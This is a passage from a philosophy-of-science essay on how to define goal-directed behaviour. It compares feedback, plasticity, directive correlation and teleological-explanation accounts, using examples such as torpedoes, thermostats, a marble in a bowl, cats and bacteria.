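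Scheffler's argument therefore refutes the claim that purposive behavior requires signals from the goal. Placing the reference state inside the system repairs the definition for goals such as temperatures and speeds. For absent objects such as gold, the repair is incomplete until someone explains, without using the idea of purpose, what makes an inner state about gold. The repair also has the same drawback as the reply to the droplet, because the defender must now consider what is inside the system.

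### Which outcome is the goal

When a torpedo hits a ship, it also makes a loud noise, frightens the fish, empties its battery and adds metal to the seabed. All of these effects regularly follow from the same steering process. Taylor suspected that we pick out the collision as the goal because we know what torpedoes are for.

The feedback definition answers this better than he allowed. The torpedo corrects its bearing to the ship, and it would steer the same way if the explosion were silent or the fish had left. The side effects are outcomes of the process, but they play no part in the feedback loop. The definition therefore lets us distinguish a goal from a mere result without consulting the designer. Tugby mentions a related case from Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, in which a weapon turns out to be organized to kill innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intention. If we identified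 the goal by asking the designer, we would get this case wrong.

The answer is less helpful when no error is visible. In 1963, Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing comes out. He directed the example at the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who had analyzed purpose through the various conditions under which behavior reaches an end, but it applies equally to feedback. The cat keeps still, and its posture fits both the hypothesis that it is after a mouse and the hypothesis that it is after a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals, and Tugby describes it as underdetermination, meaning that the observed behavior is compatible with many goals.

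Scheffler anticipated the natural reply that we can identify the cat's goal by what it would do, and objected that this test yields too many goals. The cat would pounce if a mouse appeared and give chase if the mouse dodged. But it would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it does not follow that it was crouching there for cream.

It can also miss real purposes. Tugby supposes that the cat's owner would offer it salmon at the very moment a mouse came out. The cat would lose interest and not catch the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one until then. The philosopher Lowell Nissen gave human examples in 1981. A man may intend to unlock a door even though he would give up at once if the lock looked intimidating, and someone may intend to lift a weight even though it would cause a muscle injury within a second.

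Tugby compares these cases with a well-known puzzle about dispositions, properties such as being fragile or being electrically live. A wire can be live even if a device would cut the power the instant a conductor touched it. This is a problem for the natural definition of a live wire as one from which current would flow on contact. One repair, due to David Lewis, adds the condition that the object keeps the relevant internal properties for long enough. For the cat, this means asking what it would do if a mouse appeared and its psychological state stayed the same, which deals with the salmon but not with outside interference. A bird of prey may be trying to kill even though confusing shadows make it miss slightly every time, so that it only wounds its prey. Adding "unless some obstacle prevents it" doesn't help if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, because the condition then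 means only that the bird would kill its prey unless something happened so that it didn't.

These difficulties are serious for an account that identifies goals by the outcomes a system would reach, but less so for one based on feedback, which identifies them by what the system corrects. If the animal is wounded but still moving, a bird trying to kill it should strike again because an error remains, while a bird trying to wound it should stop. This difference can show even if the shadows spoil every strike. Similarly, the cat's willingness to leave the hole for cream shows that cream attracts it, but not what keeps it at the hole. To learn that, an experimenter would have to see whether the cat stayed after the smell of mice was removed from the hole and, in a separate test, after it learned that there was no cream in the house. A cat waiting for a mouse should respond to the first change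 but not the second.

This won't settle every question, since the smell of mice is different from an actual mouse, and the same experiment leaves open whether the cat wants to eat the animal or only to chase it. Tugby doubts that goals can be analyzed through conditional statements, and explores the idea that being goal-directed is a real and irreducible power of certain complex systems. On this view, statements about what the cat would do are true because of this power and are only symptoms of it. The cat's goal would then not depend on any observer, but an investigator would still need the experiments to find out whether that goal is a mouse or cream.

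The multiplicity of goals is thus a reason to require that anyone applying the definition specify which variable the loop corrects and support this with evidence beyond a stretch of observed behavior. It isn't a counterexample to the claim that feedback is sufficient for purposive behavior, or to the claim that it is necessary.

### Whose goal it is

The philosopher Hans Jonas objected in a 1953 critique of cybernetics that the definition confuses serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the purposes of the navy that launches it. Feedback connects its sensing and moving parts, but Jonas held that sensing and moving do not add up to a purpose unless something also wants or needs the result. He argued that an animal has something at stake in what it does because it must keep taking in food and air to stay alive, whereas a machine remains what it is when someone switches it off.

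Nahas revives the charge in his dissertation, arguing that the cybernetic account, along with the behaviorist theories before it and some biological theories after it, failed to recognize that a goal must originate in an agent to whom one can ascribe it. He relies on a distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose, which he traces to Aristotle and Kant. A knife gets its purpose from its maker or user, while an organism's own activity directs it toward its own growth, survival and reproduction. He concludes that thinkers who model organisms on machines have the order of explanation backwards, because a machine has a function only through its contribution to some agent's goal.

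The weapon that kills the wrong people partly answers the objection that a machine's purpose is borrowed from its designer. The designer did not want those deaths, so the steering toward the victims is a fact about the weapon, whether or not it counts as a purpose. Tugby adds that, for theories of this type, a system that came about by accident could still be goal-directed if it were organized in the right way. The 1943 paper similarly distinguished a gun's usefulness from a torpedo's steering.

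Jonas could accept all this and reply that it misses the point, because nothing goes wrong *for* the weapon if it fails. A 3-degree gap between a room's temperature and the thermostat's setting is an error only in the engineer's sense of a difference that drives the heater, and the thermostat is no worse off if the gap persists. A person whose body temperature is 3 degrees too low, however, is in danger. Bedau reached a related conclusion from the equilibrium problem, that theories of systems leave out value.

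The difference does seem real, but whether it defeats the feedback definition depends on what the definition is meant to capture. If "purposive" means that something matters to the system, feedback is clearly not sufficient, however the loop is refined. If it means that behavior is aimed at an outcome, having something at stake is a further property, and one can occur without the other. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies of it. The sting is aimed at the intruder as accurately as a torpedo at its target, but it does nothing for the bee's own survival. Jonas might reply that only a creature with needs could have come to sting, but that would be a claim about where aims come from, and it would need its own argument.

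Nahas makes the stronger claim that the very meaning of teleology requires an agent. This could serve as a criterion only if we could recognize agents without already recognizing goals. But he proposes that agents are systems that pursue a particular way of life, which they realize through the coherence of many goal-directed activities over the life cycle. To apply this to an unfamiliar creature, an investigator would first have to find out which of its activities are goal-directed.

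## Reaching the same end under varied conditions

The heater with its thermometer outside the house gets no feedback from the room, yet it keeps the room at 20 degrees on both mild and cold days. The thermostat does much the same by another mechanism. Both can count as purposive if the criterion is whether the system would still have reached its end under different conditions, regardless of mechanism. The biologist E. S. Russell gave a version of this criterion in 1945. Tugby notes that he made "the use of alternative means towards the same end" part of the hallmark of goal-directed behavior. But "means" and "end" already imply a purpose, so later philosophers tried to express the idea without those words.

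### Plasticity

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), Braithwaite divides the causes of a system's behavior into its own initial state and the conditions around it. He uses the term "variancy" for the collection of every set of surrounding conditions under which a system with a given initial state would reach a certain outcome. Behavior is plastic with respect to that outcome if the variancy has more than one member, and the larger the variancy, the more plastic the behavior.

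The size of the variancy matters because when it is large, success depends little on luck. If the rock had fallen a few inches to one side, or the pipe had been slightly wider, the water would have kept running. The torpedo would have reached the ship from either the north or the south, even if the ship had sped up or turned.

Differences in conditions can count only if they change how the system reaches the outcome. A rock that blocks a pipe would also have blocked it on a different day or if the pipe had been another color, and anyone can extend this list of conditions indefinitely.

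Even then, it isn't always clear which of two lists is longer. Suppose the goal is to keep a room within 2 degrees of 20. With its burner at full power, the earlier thermostat (with a gain of 9) succeeds down to 0 degrees outdoors, while the heater with the outdoor thermometer succeeds however cold it gets. If both burners lose a third of their power, the thermostat succeeds down to 6 degrees and the other heater only down to 14. Each device therefore succeeds in some conditions where the other fails. To say which is more plastic, someone has to decide how much weight to give success in severe cold relative to success with a weak burner.

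Random movement poses a more serious difficulty. Someone who tosses a coin before each step to choose between left and right on an endless street will eventually reach any given door, wherever the walk began. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, point out that this holds in one and two dimensions unless a boundary or a repelling force interferes. If plasticity only requires reaching the outcome from many starting points, the coin-tosser fully meets that requirement.

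Theories of this kind, which Nissen called "trial and success" theories, also face the opposite problem, of purposes that never succeed. Counterfactual conditions help with the prospector in the stream without gold, because his variancy can include circumstances in which the stream contains some. But no conditions would lead an alchemist to the philosopher's stone, so the alchemist's variancy is empty and doesn't distinguish him from a brick, whose variancy is also empty.

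### Directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) starts from the match between what a system does and what its surroundings require. His definition involves a response *R*, a state of the environment *E* at the same time, and a later outcome *G*. The response is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to *G*, if there is an earlier variable that meets two conditions:

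- The earlier variable could have taken other values, within some set, and any such change would have changed both *R* and *E*.
- Each value in the set produces a pair of *R* and *E* that leads to *G*, and no other pairing of these responses and environments would lead to *G*.

Sommerhoff called the earlier variable the coenetic variable, meaning roughly the shared one. For the heater with the outdoor thermometer, it can be the outdoor temperature at noon, which affects both the heat supplied a minute later and the outdoor temperature then. *G* is a room at 20 degrees. The table gives the temperature at which the room would settle for each combination of heat and outdoor temperature.

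| Heat supplied | 10° outdoors | 5° outdoors | 0° outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 20° | 15° | 10° |
| 15 degrees | 25° | 20° | 15° |
| 20 degrees | 30° | 25° | 20° |

The device produces only the pairs on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and only those pairs give 20 degrees. The other six never occur while the device works properly, but the definition needs them to show that the result depends on the match. A doorman may wear a thicker coat on cold mornings, but his coat isn't directively correlated with the weather with respect to the sunset, since the sun would set after any combination of coat and weather.

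This definition also accounts well for the snake that strikes too fast to correct its aim. The frog's position just before the strike determines both where the frog is during the strike and where the snake aims. Had the frog been further left, the strike would have gone further left, and a strike to the right would have missed. The rock fails the test because nothing earlier would have changed the rock's size and the pipe's width together.

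Sommerhoff's definition has two problems. First, its requirement that no other pair succeed is too strict for a goal with some tolerance. If anything from 18 to 22 degrees will do, then 11 degrees of heating works as well as 10 on a 10-degree day, so the investigator has to group similar values before applying the definition. Second, the definition gives *R* and *E* the same role. If the heating is directively correlated with the weather, then the weather is directively correlated with the heating, but nobody thinks the weather is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. We know the heating is doing the adapting because we know somebody chose the heater's rule to suit the weather, and the definition leaves out this history.

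### Nagel's independence condition and the marble

The marble in the bowl is a harder case than the rock. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, so its variancy is large. It also seems to satisfy Sommerhoff's definition. The point of release determines both which side of the center the marble is on and which way the slope pushes it. The slope always pushes it toward the center, whereas a mismatched pair, such as a marble on the left being pushed left, would send it away. The marble is not an isolated case. Suppes remarks in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that the search for stability results in mechanics resembles biologists' arguments about persistence.

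Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, tried to exclude such cases by adding a requirement about the system's organization. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), he considers a system with several variables that affect whether it stays in a state *G*. A change in one variable would by itself take the system out of *G*. In a goal-directed system, changes in the other variables compensate for it, as long as the first change stays within certain limits. The variables must also be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment does not restrict the possible values of the others at that moment. Nagel returned to the subject in lectures published as *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977).

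One of his examples is the regulation of water in the blood. The kidneys remove more water when someone drinks a lot and retain it when someone is short of water. The rate of removal and the blood's water content are independent variables, because any rate could occur at any water content. Alcohol, for example, makes the kidneys keep removing water from someone who is already dehydrated.

With the marble, the obvious variables are its distance *x* from the center and the force that pushes it back. Near the bottom of a round bowl, this force is

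−*mgx*/*r*,

where *m* is the marble's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *r* the radius of the bowl's curve. Once *x* is given, only one value of the force is possible. The variables are not independent, so the marble is not goal-directed.

But the thermostat's heating was 9(20 − *y*), so the room temperature *y* also determines the heating. The heating might have been different at the same temperature if someone had rewired the device, just as the force on the marble might have been different at the same distance in a flatter bowl. An investigator can get the intended verdicts by treating the wiring as changeable and the bowl as fixed, but the independence condition doesn't justify treating them differently.

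A better reply relies on Nagel's phrase about a given moment. A real heater lags behind changes in the room's temperature. Just after someone opens a window, the room may be at 15 degrees while the heater is still running at the level suited to 19. The force on the marble never lags behind its position. This difference does separate the two cases, but it oddly implies that a thermostat improved until it responded instantly would no longer be goal-directed, even though it would regulate the room better.

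The reply also fails if the investigator describes the marble by its position and velocity. These are independent, since a marble at any point can be moving at any speed in either direction. They also compensate for each other in Nagel's sense. If a finger pushes the marble aside, its velocity changes so that it rolls back, and friction eventually brings it to rest at the bottom.

Nagel's defenders can answer that velocity is only the rate at which position changes, and that, as Lee and McShea present his view, the compensation has to come from another part of the system. The torpedo has many parts that respond to one another, from the detector to the rudder, while the marble in the bowl has no such mechanism. This requirement is reasonable, and close to the one that excluded the falling droplet, but it makes the verdict depend on what counts as a part and what counts as a response. The bowl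 dents under the marble, too slightly to see, and this deformation pushes the marble back. A physicist who included the deformation could count the bowl as a second part that responds to the marble.

The independence condition therefore excludes the marble only after an investigator has chosen the variables and the level of detail. The usual choice isn't arbitrary, since hardly anyone needs to model the dent to predict where a marble will stop. But the condition doesn't determine that choice, and wanting to exclude the marble can't justify it if the condition is supposed to explain why the marble doesn't count as purposive.

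### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Later writers usually pair plasticity with persistence. Tugby defines a system as persistent with respect to an outcome if it stays on course by compensating for disturbances "within a certain range". Plasticity, in this usage, is the ability to reach the outcome from different starting points and by different routes. A torpedo that can reach a ship whether it is launched from the south or the west is plastic. If the noise of passing whales draws it off course and it turns back to the ship once they have gone, it is also persistent.

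Lee and McShea, both biologists, turned the two properties into measurements. For persistence, they count the moves that bring the system closer to the goal and correct for chance:

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*).

*G* is the number of moves toward the goal, *N* is the total number of moves, and *R* is the proportion of moves that would be toward the goal if the system moved at random. These letters are unrelated to Sommerhoff's. A system that moves at random scores about 0, and one that always moves toward the goal scores 1.

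They measure plasticity by path length, which solves the coin-tosser problem. They plot path length against starting distance, fit a straight line, and divide 1 by its slope to get the score. The score is 1 if each extra inch of starting distance adds one inch to the path, and 0.2 if it adds five.

They applied both measures to the bacterium *E. coli*, using recordings of cells swimming in a channel where the concentration of a chemical that attracts them rose steadily toward one end. The bacterium swims straight for a while, then tumbles and heads off in a random direction, and its straight runs are longer when the concentration is rising. In a typical stretch of the channel, 13,309 of 25,583 moves went toward the higher concentration. That is 52 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, so persistence was only about 0.04.

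In 40 trials of the other demonstration, a person slid a finger along a grid on a metal plate to find a heat source hidden underneath. The person began to feel the heat at an average distance of about 10 centimeters. Within that distance, persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48. Further out, where the person could feel nothing, it was mostly lower but still usually above zero. Lee and McShea attribute the positive values there to the plate's edges. The person tended to turn back toward unexplored squares before reaching an edge, and this often led toward the heat by chance. The measure of persistence toward a goal therefore partly reflected a sensible method of searching.

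The plasticity scores reversed the order, with 0.71 for the bacterium and 0.18 for the person. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two because the tasks were so different. They still cite the reversal as evidence that persistence and plasticity are partly separate, which is a weak argument if the scores are not comparable. Their imaginary cases support the point better. Someone who zigzags toward a goal, gaining a little with almost every step, has high persistence and low plasticity, while someone who mostly dawdles but occasionally rushes straight at the goal has the reverse.

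The bacterium's high score may also be partly due to how the data were selected. The calculation used only cells that reached a chosen finishing line while the camera was following them, so it included cells that drifted there quickly by luck and excluded those that wandered off. Lee and McShea acknowledge that short paths were more likely to be included, though they see no reason to expect a systematic error in the slope. They chose the line arbitrarily, and when they moved it further up the channel, plasticity fell from 0.71 to 0.50.

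These measures cannot serve as a criterion, and Lee and McShea do not offer them as one. They intend the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they set no minimum score. This restriction matters because the marble, in a bowl of honey, would creep straight to the bottom from any starting point. It would score 1 on both measures, well above the person with the finger on the plate.

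On Duke University's *Teleology* page, McShea also proposes an explanation of why goal-directed systems have these properties. He argues that such a system always consists of something that moves inside a larger field that directs it. The sound of the ship surrounds the torpedo, so it can guide the torpedo from wherever it starts or strays. Nagel looked for the source of direction in the system's internal organization, whereas McShea puts much of it outside. But the bowl also directs the marble from wherever it strays. McShea adds that a goal-directed thing needs a balance between direction from the field and freedom to wander, and he denies that a helium atom in a balloon is goal-directed. The marble seems to have both, since a finger can push it aside and the bowl will bring it back.

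### Describing goal-directedness and explaining it

Nagel's organized parts and McShea's fields are meant to explain how systems reach the same end in different conditions. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue that a definition of goal-directedness should leave out what explains it, for two reasons. First, nobody can judge an explanation before establishing what it has to explain. Second, a definition that requires a particular mechanism settles in advance a question that experiments should answer. Ernst Mayr, for example, required goal-directed behavior to follow a genetic program. Some bird species inherit their songs and others learn them, and under Mayr's requirement the learned songs would not be goal-directed. Similarly, researchers are still investigating whether birds build nests by following simple rules or by using memory and learning.

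This is a good reason to prefer plasticity or directive correlation to the feedback definition, since neither prescribes a mechanism. But Nagel added his requirement about parts to exclude the marble, and without that requirement the marble counts as purposive. A purely descriptive account needs another way to exclude it.

Hill and colleagues propose that goal-directed activity is subject to standards of correctness, meaning that it can happen too early or too late, in the wrong place, or by mistake. Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury normally exposes. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker for the injury, which platelets do not detect directly. Feeding likewise stops in response to markers such as a stretched stomach, because nutrients can take hours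 to reach the tissues, and an animal that waited for them would eat far too much. Markers also make mistakes possible. If the sequence appears on a fatty deposit in an artery, platelets may form a clot where there is no injury and block the artery.

A marble that sticks halfway down a bowl has not made a mistake in this sense, so the proposal excludes it. The proposal also shows a weakness in plasticity as a criterion. Suppose an investigator asks whether the goal of platelets is to stop blood loss or to clot wherever the amino acid sequence appears. Platelets clot at the sequence in more circumstances than they stop blood loss, including the case of the fatty deposit. If a larger variancy were a reason to prefer one description of the goal, the investigator would choose clotting at the sequence, and the blocked artery would count as a success.

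Hill and colleagues avoid this result because they start from goals such as preventing fatal blood loss, and they require only that people agree that organisms have such goals. That assumption is modest for blood loss, but it does not help with a torpedo that chases a decoy. A torpedo has no survival to protect, so the standard of correctness would have to come from its designers or users.

### Who sets the range of conditions

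All of these accounts rely on a range of conditions, but none provides a basis for choosing that range. No system reaches its end in every circumstance. A hard enough push sends the marble out of the bowl, and a thermostat cannot keep a room warm once the roof has gone. But almost any system reaches its end if the range is narrow enough. Lee and McShea acknowledge a related choice. When a bacterium seeks both food and light, the investigator treats the light as a goal or as an interference to be subtracted, depending on what they want to measure.

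Once someone has specified the range of conditions, it is a matter of fact whether a system would reach a given outcome throughout it. For example, the heater with the outdoor thermometer would keep the room at 20 degrees in any frost, provided the windows were shut. The difficulty is justifying the choice of range without appealing to the investigator's interests.

Plasticity could be measured over the conditions that a system actually meets, but then moving a thermostat from Oslo to Singapore would change its plasticity although nothing inside it had changed. It could instead be measured over the range of conditions for which somebody designed the system, or in which natural selection shaped it. This would give platelets a range of real injuries and a thermostat a range of ordinary winters, and no investigator would have to choose either. However, supporters of the plasticity approach treat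 goal-directedness as what Tugby calls a "here-and-now" property, independent of the system's history. If history set the range, two physically identical thermostats could differ in plasticity because one was built for Norwegian winters and the other came together by accident.

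## Behavior that occurs because of its consequences

A person who tosses a coin before each step will eventually reach the baker's door, but none of the steps occurs because it leads there. The philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who attacked the feedback definition) made this kind of connection his criterion in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). On his account, we explain an event teleologically when we explain it by a law that makes its occurrence "dependent on that event's being required for some end" (quoted in Stout 1991, *The Teleological Explanation of Action*). Suppose a cat climbs a fence when a bird lands on the far side. The explanation is teleological if the cat climbs because catching the bird now requires climbing.

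A teleological law singles out a result toward which things tend and implies that it will come about unless something interferes. Taylor contrasted such laws with Newton's principle of inertia, which singles out no such result for moving bodies.

### Testing for a goal from outside

Taylor thought that an investigator could test a law of this kind by observation, without examining the cat's internal workings. Whether the cat must climb to catch the bird depends on where the bird, the cat and the fence are, and the investigator can establish their positions before the cat moves. The investigator can then move the bird or take a plank out of the fence, work out what the cat must now do to catch the bird, and see whether the cat does it.

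Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, states the law more exactly. An animal has *G* as a goal if, for every action *A* within its powers, it reliably does *A* whenever its situation and build are such that doing *A* would soon get it to *G*. A mouse with the goal of eating cheese climbs when climbing leads to cheese and digs when digging does. These movements use different muscles and have only their result in common.

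An investigator also has to rule out simpler explanations. Bennett imagines an animal that makes a particular movement whenever it meets a particular smell. The smell usually means a leopard, and the movement usually gets the animal away. To find out whether the animal's goal is to escape leopards, we have to give it other evidence of a leopard and put it where a different movement is needed. If it still does what would save it, a law about leopards covers cases that a law about the smell misses. If it responds only to the smell, Bennett prefers the law about the smell, which is more basic and uses concepts that apply more widely.

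This rule excludes the thermostat. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett uses the thermostat to illustrate the structure of goal-directed thought: it "wants" the room warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will warm it, and closes the switch. But a single physical generalization, that the switch closes whenever the sensor is cooler than the setting, covers everything the device does, so talk of goals adds nothing.

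Bennett allows an explanation by goals when it provides patterns of prediction "that mechanism does not easily provide", but what is easy depends partly on what the investigator knows. A scientist with a complete model of the mouse's brain might predict every movement without mentioning cheese. The mouse would still do whatever led to cheese, whichever explanation the scientist preferred.

Taylor saw a conflict between purpose and causal explanation. He thought that whether human behavior follows teleological or mechanistic laws was an empirical question that the evidence could not yet answer. Sher (1975), in *Charles Taylor on purpose and causation*, argues that even if Taylor's account of purpose is right, every action might still have a cause. The mouse example supports Sher's argument, since nerve cells can cause each of the mouse's movements while the movements as a group follow the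 cheese.

### Wright's formula

In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), Larry Wright adapted Taylor's account into a short formula. A system *S* does *B* for the sake of *G* if and only if

- *B* tends to bring about *G*, and
- *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

"Tends to bring about" is more lenient than "is required for". A mouse can often reach the cheese by going around a box on either side, so neither route is required, but both tend to get it there. The wording also covers behavior that fails, since a torpedo's steering toward a ship tends to bring about a collision even if that particular torpedo runs out of fuel.

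The second condition excludes accidental success. The rock stopped the water when it tumbled into the pipe, but a slightly smaller rock would have tumbled in too, even though it would have let the water past. Applying this condition does not require counting the circumstances in which the rock would have succeeded.

The formula also solves a problem with Sommerhoff's definition, which gave the heating and the weather the same role. The heater with the outdoor thermometer supplies the amount of heat it does because that amount brings the room to 20 degrees, but the match between cold weather and the heater's output is not why the weather turns cold.

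### How a tendency can be a cause

Wright's formula does not bring back the problem of backward causation. The torpedo turns because turning this way tends to bring it to the ship, which is already true when it turns. Stout similarly distinguishes a general type of result from a particular future event. In his example, a thirsty person would normally get a drink, but their mouth has been sewn shut, so they get an intravenous drip instead. The explanation requires only that whatever determines which action would work exist before the action, as the stitches did. The later effect of the drip does not cause the choice.

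The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose own theory concerns biological functions, questioned how a truth about the present case could cause something else in the present. She proposed instead that *B* occurs because *past* instances of *B* brought about *G*. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, replies that the tendency of one kind of thing to cause another is a standing fact about how the world works, not a fact about a particular moment, and that such facts can enter into causal explanations.

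Turning left tends to bring the torpedo to the ship because the ship is on the left, and the torpedo turns left because sound from the ship reaches its left-hand sensor. The ship's position therefore both makes the turn effective and causes it. In a trained animal, past success can connect a behavior's effects to its occurrence.

Both versions avoid backward causation, but they can disagree about particular cases. Suppose a mouse has found cheese on the right every day for a month, and this morning the experimenter put the cheese on the left. The mouse turns right. It did so for the sake of the cheese if past instances count, but not if only the present tendency counts, since turning right no longer leads to cheese. The verdicts are reversed for a mouse that sees cheese tied to the far end of a string and pulls the string for the first time. Koons similarly objects that, on Millikan's theory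 of functions, a new adaptation has no function when it first appears.

### Dependence without a goal

The formula still applies to some things that have no goals. Koons gives the example of ice that holds open the crevice it lies in. The ice remains because the crevice is open, so it remains because it tends to keep the crevice open. The rock in the pipe is a similar case once it has lodged. The water behind it presses it into place, and a rock that let the water past would be under less pressure and might come loose. According to the formula, then, the rock stays for the sake of keeping the pipe dry, although it did not fall in for that reason.

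Koons excludes the ice by adding conditions to his definition of function. A thing's functions must mostly support one another, and this harmony must help to explain why things of that kind exist. Organisms meet these conditions, and he believes artifacts do too. The conditions are reasonable for hearts and wings, but they concern the whole system, whereas Wright meant his formula to classify a piece of behavior. It is also unclear how they apply to a thermostat, which has only one function.

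Stout discusses a similar case from Woodfield (1976), in which water stands higher in one arm of a U-shaped tube than in the other. The higher level seems to fall because its falling tends to equalize the two. Stout replies that a means has to be a separate process that leads to the end, whereas the water's falling under gravity *is* the equalizing. This sounds right for the tube and for the marble in the bowl, but it makes the verdict depend on how we count processes, much as Nagel's made it depend on how we count parts.

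In another of Stout's examples, dirty dishes are a health hazard, which leads someone to threaten a man with death unless he washes them. He washes them to save his life. His washing tends to remove the hazard, and he does it because of the hazard, indirectly, through the threat, but removing the hazard is not his aim. If the person making the threat cared about hygiene, the washing did serve a goal, but it was that person's goal, and the formula does not specify whose goal the behavior serves.

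### When the behavior would not work

Mistaken actions are a bigger problem for Wright's formula because they can fail its first condition, that the behavior tends to bring about the goal. Someone who throws water on burning oil is trying to put the fire out, but water makes an oil fire spread. The formula therefore implies that he does not throw the water for the sake of putting the fire out.

A defender could say that "tends" applies to kinds of behavior, and that throwing water on fires usually puts them out. The same answer helps with Scheffler's missing goal objects. Panning streams tends to produce gold, so the prospector can pan for the sake of gold in a stream that has none. But a single act belongs to several kinds. Throwing water on burning oil is also throwing water on a fire, and only the more general kind of act tends to put the fire out. The investigator gets the right verdict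 only by choosing the description under which the act makes sense, and it makes sense under that description because the man believed that water would work. No choice of description helps with the alchemist, because no kind of action tends to produce the philosopher's stone.

Bennett argues that some reference to information is unavoidable. For any animal and any supposed goal, he could arrange things so that the animal would reach that goal only by lying down and standing up three times in quick succession. No animal would do this unless it somehow learned of the arrangement. He therefore amends the law so that the animal does *A* when it has the *information* that *A* leads to *G*. He calls having information in this broad sense "registration" and treats belief as one kind of it. Taylor had a similar provision. According to Sher, Taylor required purposive action to involve intentionality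 on the agent's part as well as to have a teleological explanation.

These amendments seem to give up on defining goals without mentioning anything inside the system. Stout tries to avoid this by deriving beliefs from behavior. In his view, a person believes something if other facts explain the person's behavior in a way that works *as if* the belief were true. The man at the fire runs to the tap rather than the bookcase, picks the bucket without a hole, and aims at the flames. Each choice depends on what would get water onto the fire. Only the last step, from getting water onto the fire to putting it out, fails to match the world, and we locate his mistake there because the other steps match. The alchemist likewise lights the furnace because lighting it will melt the lead.

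The method works only if much of the behavior succeeds, so we cannot use it to attribute a false belief to a system that acts only once and fails.

### Woodfield's inner states

Woodfield's *Teleology* gives an internalist account of purposive behavior, which explains the behavior by the organism's inner states. An organism does *B* in order to achieve *G* when an inner state causes *B*, and this state includes a desire for *G* and a belief that *B* will lead to *G*, or analogous states. The goal is the object of the desire. Woodfield calls Taylor's and Wright's theories externalist because they identify goal-directed behavior without reference to inner states. Biological functions need a different account, since a heart has no desires. Stout distinguishes functional descriptions, which concern things that happen because they are good, from purposive descriptions, which concern things that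 happen because someone believes them to be good.

Explaining action by desires and beliefs accounts for every kind of mistake. A person can want gold and believe that a stream contains some when it contains none, and can likewise want the philosopher's stone and believe it can be found, although it does not exist. Donald Davidson, another defender of inner causes, observed that your stepping on my toes explains my stepping on yours only if I believe that you did it, and that this belief explains my action even if it is false. This may suggest that only beliefs, and never the facts, explain action.

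Stout rejects this step because it assumes that one complete explanation of something leaves no room for another that is equally basic. He imagines releasing a gas on one side of a room, with a sensor on the other side that registers the arrival of ten molecules. The general process of diffusion explains why the sensor responds, and so do the separate paths of the ten molecules. Neither explanation makes the other false or superfluous. Similarly, a thirsty person may go to the tap both because water comes out of it and because they believe it does.

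His other objection is that we cannot first identify an intention and then use it to decide which behavior is purposive. Whether a person has a certain intention depends, he argues, on how that person would behave in an indefinite number of hypothetical situations. The difficulty is greater with unfamiliar systems. To learn whether a state inside the torpedo stands for ships or for noise, an engineer would have to move ships and noises around and see which the torpedo followed.

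Acts based on mistaken beliefs show that Wright's formula is not a necessary condition of purposive behavior, at least if we read its first clause as a claim about the particular act. Woodfield's account classifies these acts correctly, but applying it requires evidence about what the inner state represents, and much of that evidence will be of the kind that Taylor and Wright described.

### The counterfactual behind the formula

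If *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*, then ordinarily *B* would not have occurred if it had not tended to bring about *G*. An investigator can test this by changing what *B* leads to.

The test includes the word "ordinarily" because a backup cause can keep a behavior going after its consequence is removed. For example, a mouse may run right to get cheese when a draft from the left would have sent it right anyway. If the experimenter takes the cheese away, the mouse still runs right, so the experimenter has to stop the draft for the test to be informative. The system must also have a chance to detect the change. People keep pressing an elevator button for a while after the wire breaks, and then they take the stairs. Wright's formula does not specify how much time or evidence to allow.

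The test also does not specify which changes to make. When the ship moves from the left to the right, turning left no longer leads to the ship, and the torpedo turns right. But the marble also changes direction if someone tilts the bowl so that its lowest point moves from the left to the right. With a wall across the bowl, the marble still rolls down until it hits the wall, and with a net in front of the ship, a simple torpedo still steers into the net. The test gives the same result for the marble and the torpedo in both cases. To separate them, it has to include other changes or add a condition such as Stout's about separate processes.

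Stout's own standard is strict. He denies that a bird sits on its egg because sitting is the best way to incubate it, since the bird would keep sitting even if leaving the egg on a radiator worked much better, no matter how good the evidence for this was. He also compares the pancreas with a person who has diabetes. Before a large injection of glucose, keeping blood sugar at a safe level may require releasing insulin in advance. The pancreas responds only after the glucose arrives, whereas a diabetic who knows about the injection can act beforehand. Stout concludes that the pancreas, the bird and the computerized thermostat do not have goals of their own in this sense.

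Stout's comparison is uneven because he excuses the diabetic's failures when the right course was not apparent or the brain was not working properly, but does not excuse the pancreas for lacking a way to detect the coming injection. He can answer that we could tell the diabetic about the injection, whereas we would have to rebuild the pancreas to make it respond early. That is a real difference, but only in the range of changes each can adapt to. The bird does adapt to some changes, such as an egg that has rolled a little way out of the nest. The criterion would exclude most animals if it required adaptation to every relevant change, and would admit the marble if it required adaptation to only one.

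The counterfactual closely resembles Kenton and colleagues' definition of agents by how they would adapt their policy, though this is no evidence that Taylor or Wright influenced the later definition. Wright's formula applies to a single piece of behavior, whereas the later definition applies to the rule that produces it. The mouse that turns right this morning out of habit fails Wright's test as read here, but if it learns to turn left by the end of the week, its rule has adapted.

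## Testing a system by disturbance and by reversing its controls

When the experimenter moved the cheese to the left, turning right no longer led to it. Shoving the mouse sideways would not have changed where each turn led. Likewise, in the thermostat's equation, *y* = *d* + *u*, a cold night lowers *d*, the outdoor temperature, but a degree of heating still warms the room by a degree. Rewiring the heater so that it cools changes the plus sign to a minus. Researchers have used both kinds of change to test for goals, and a system can pass one test and fail the other.

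### A test for the controlled variable

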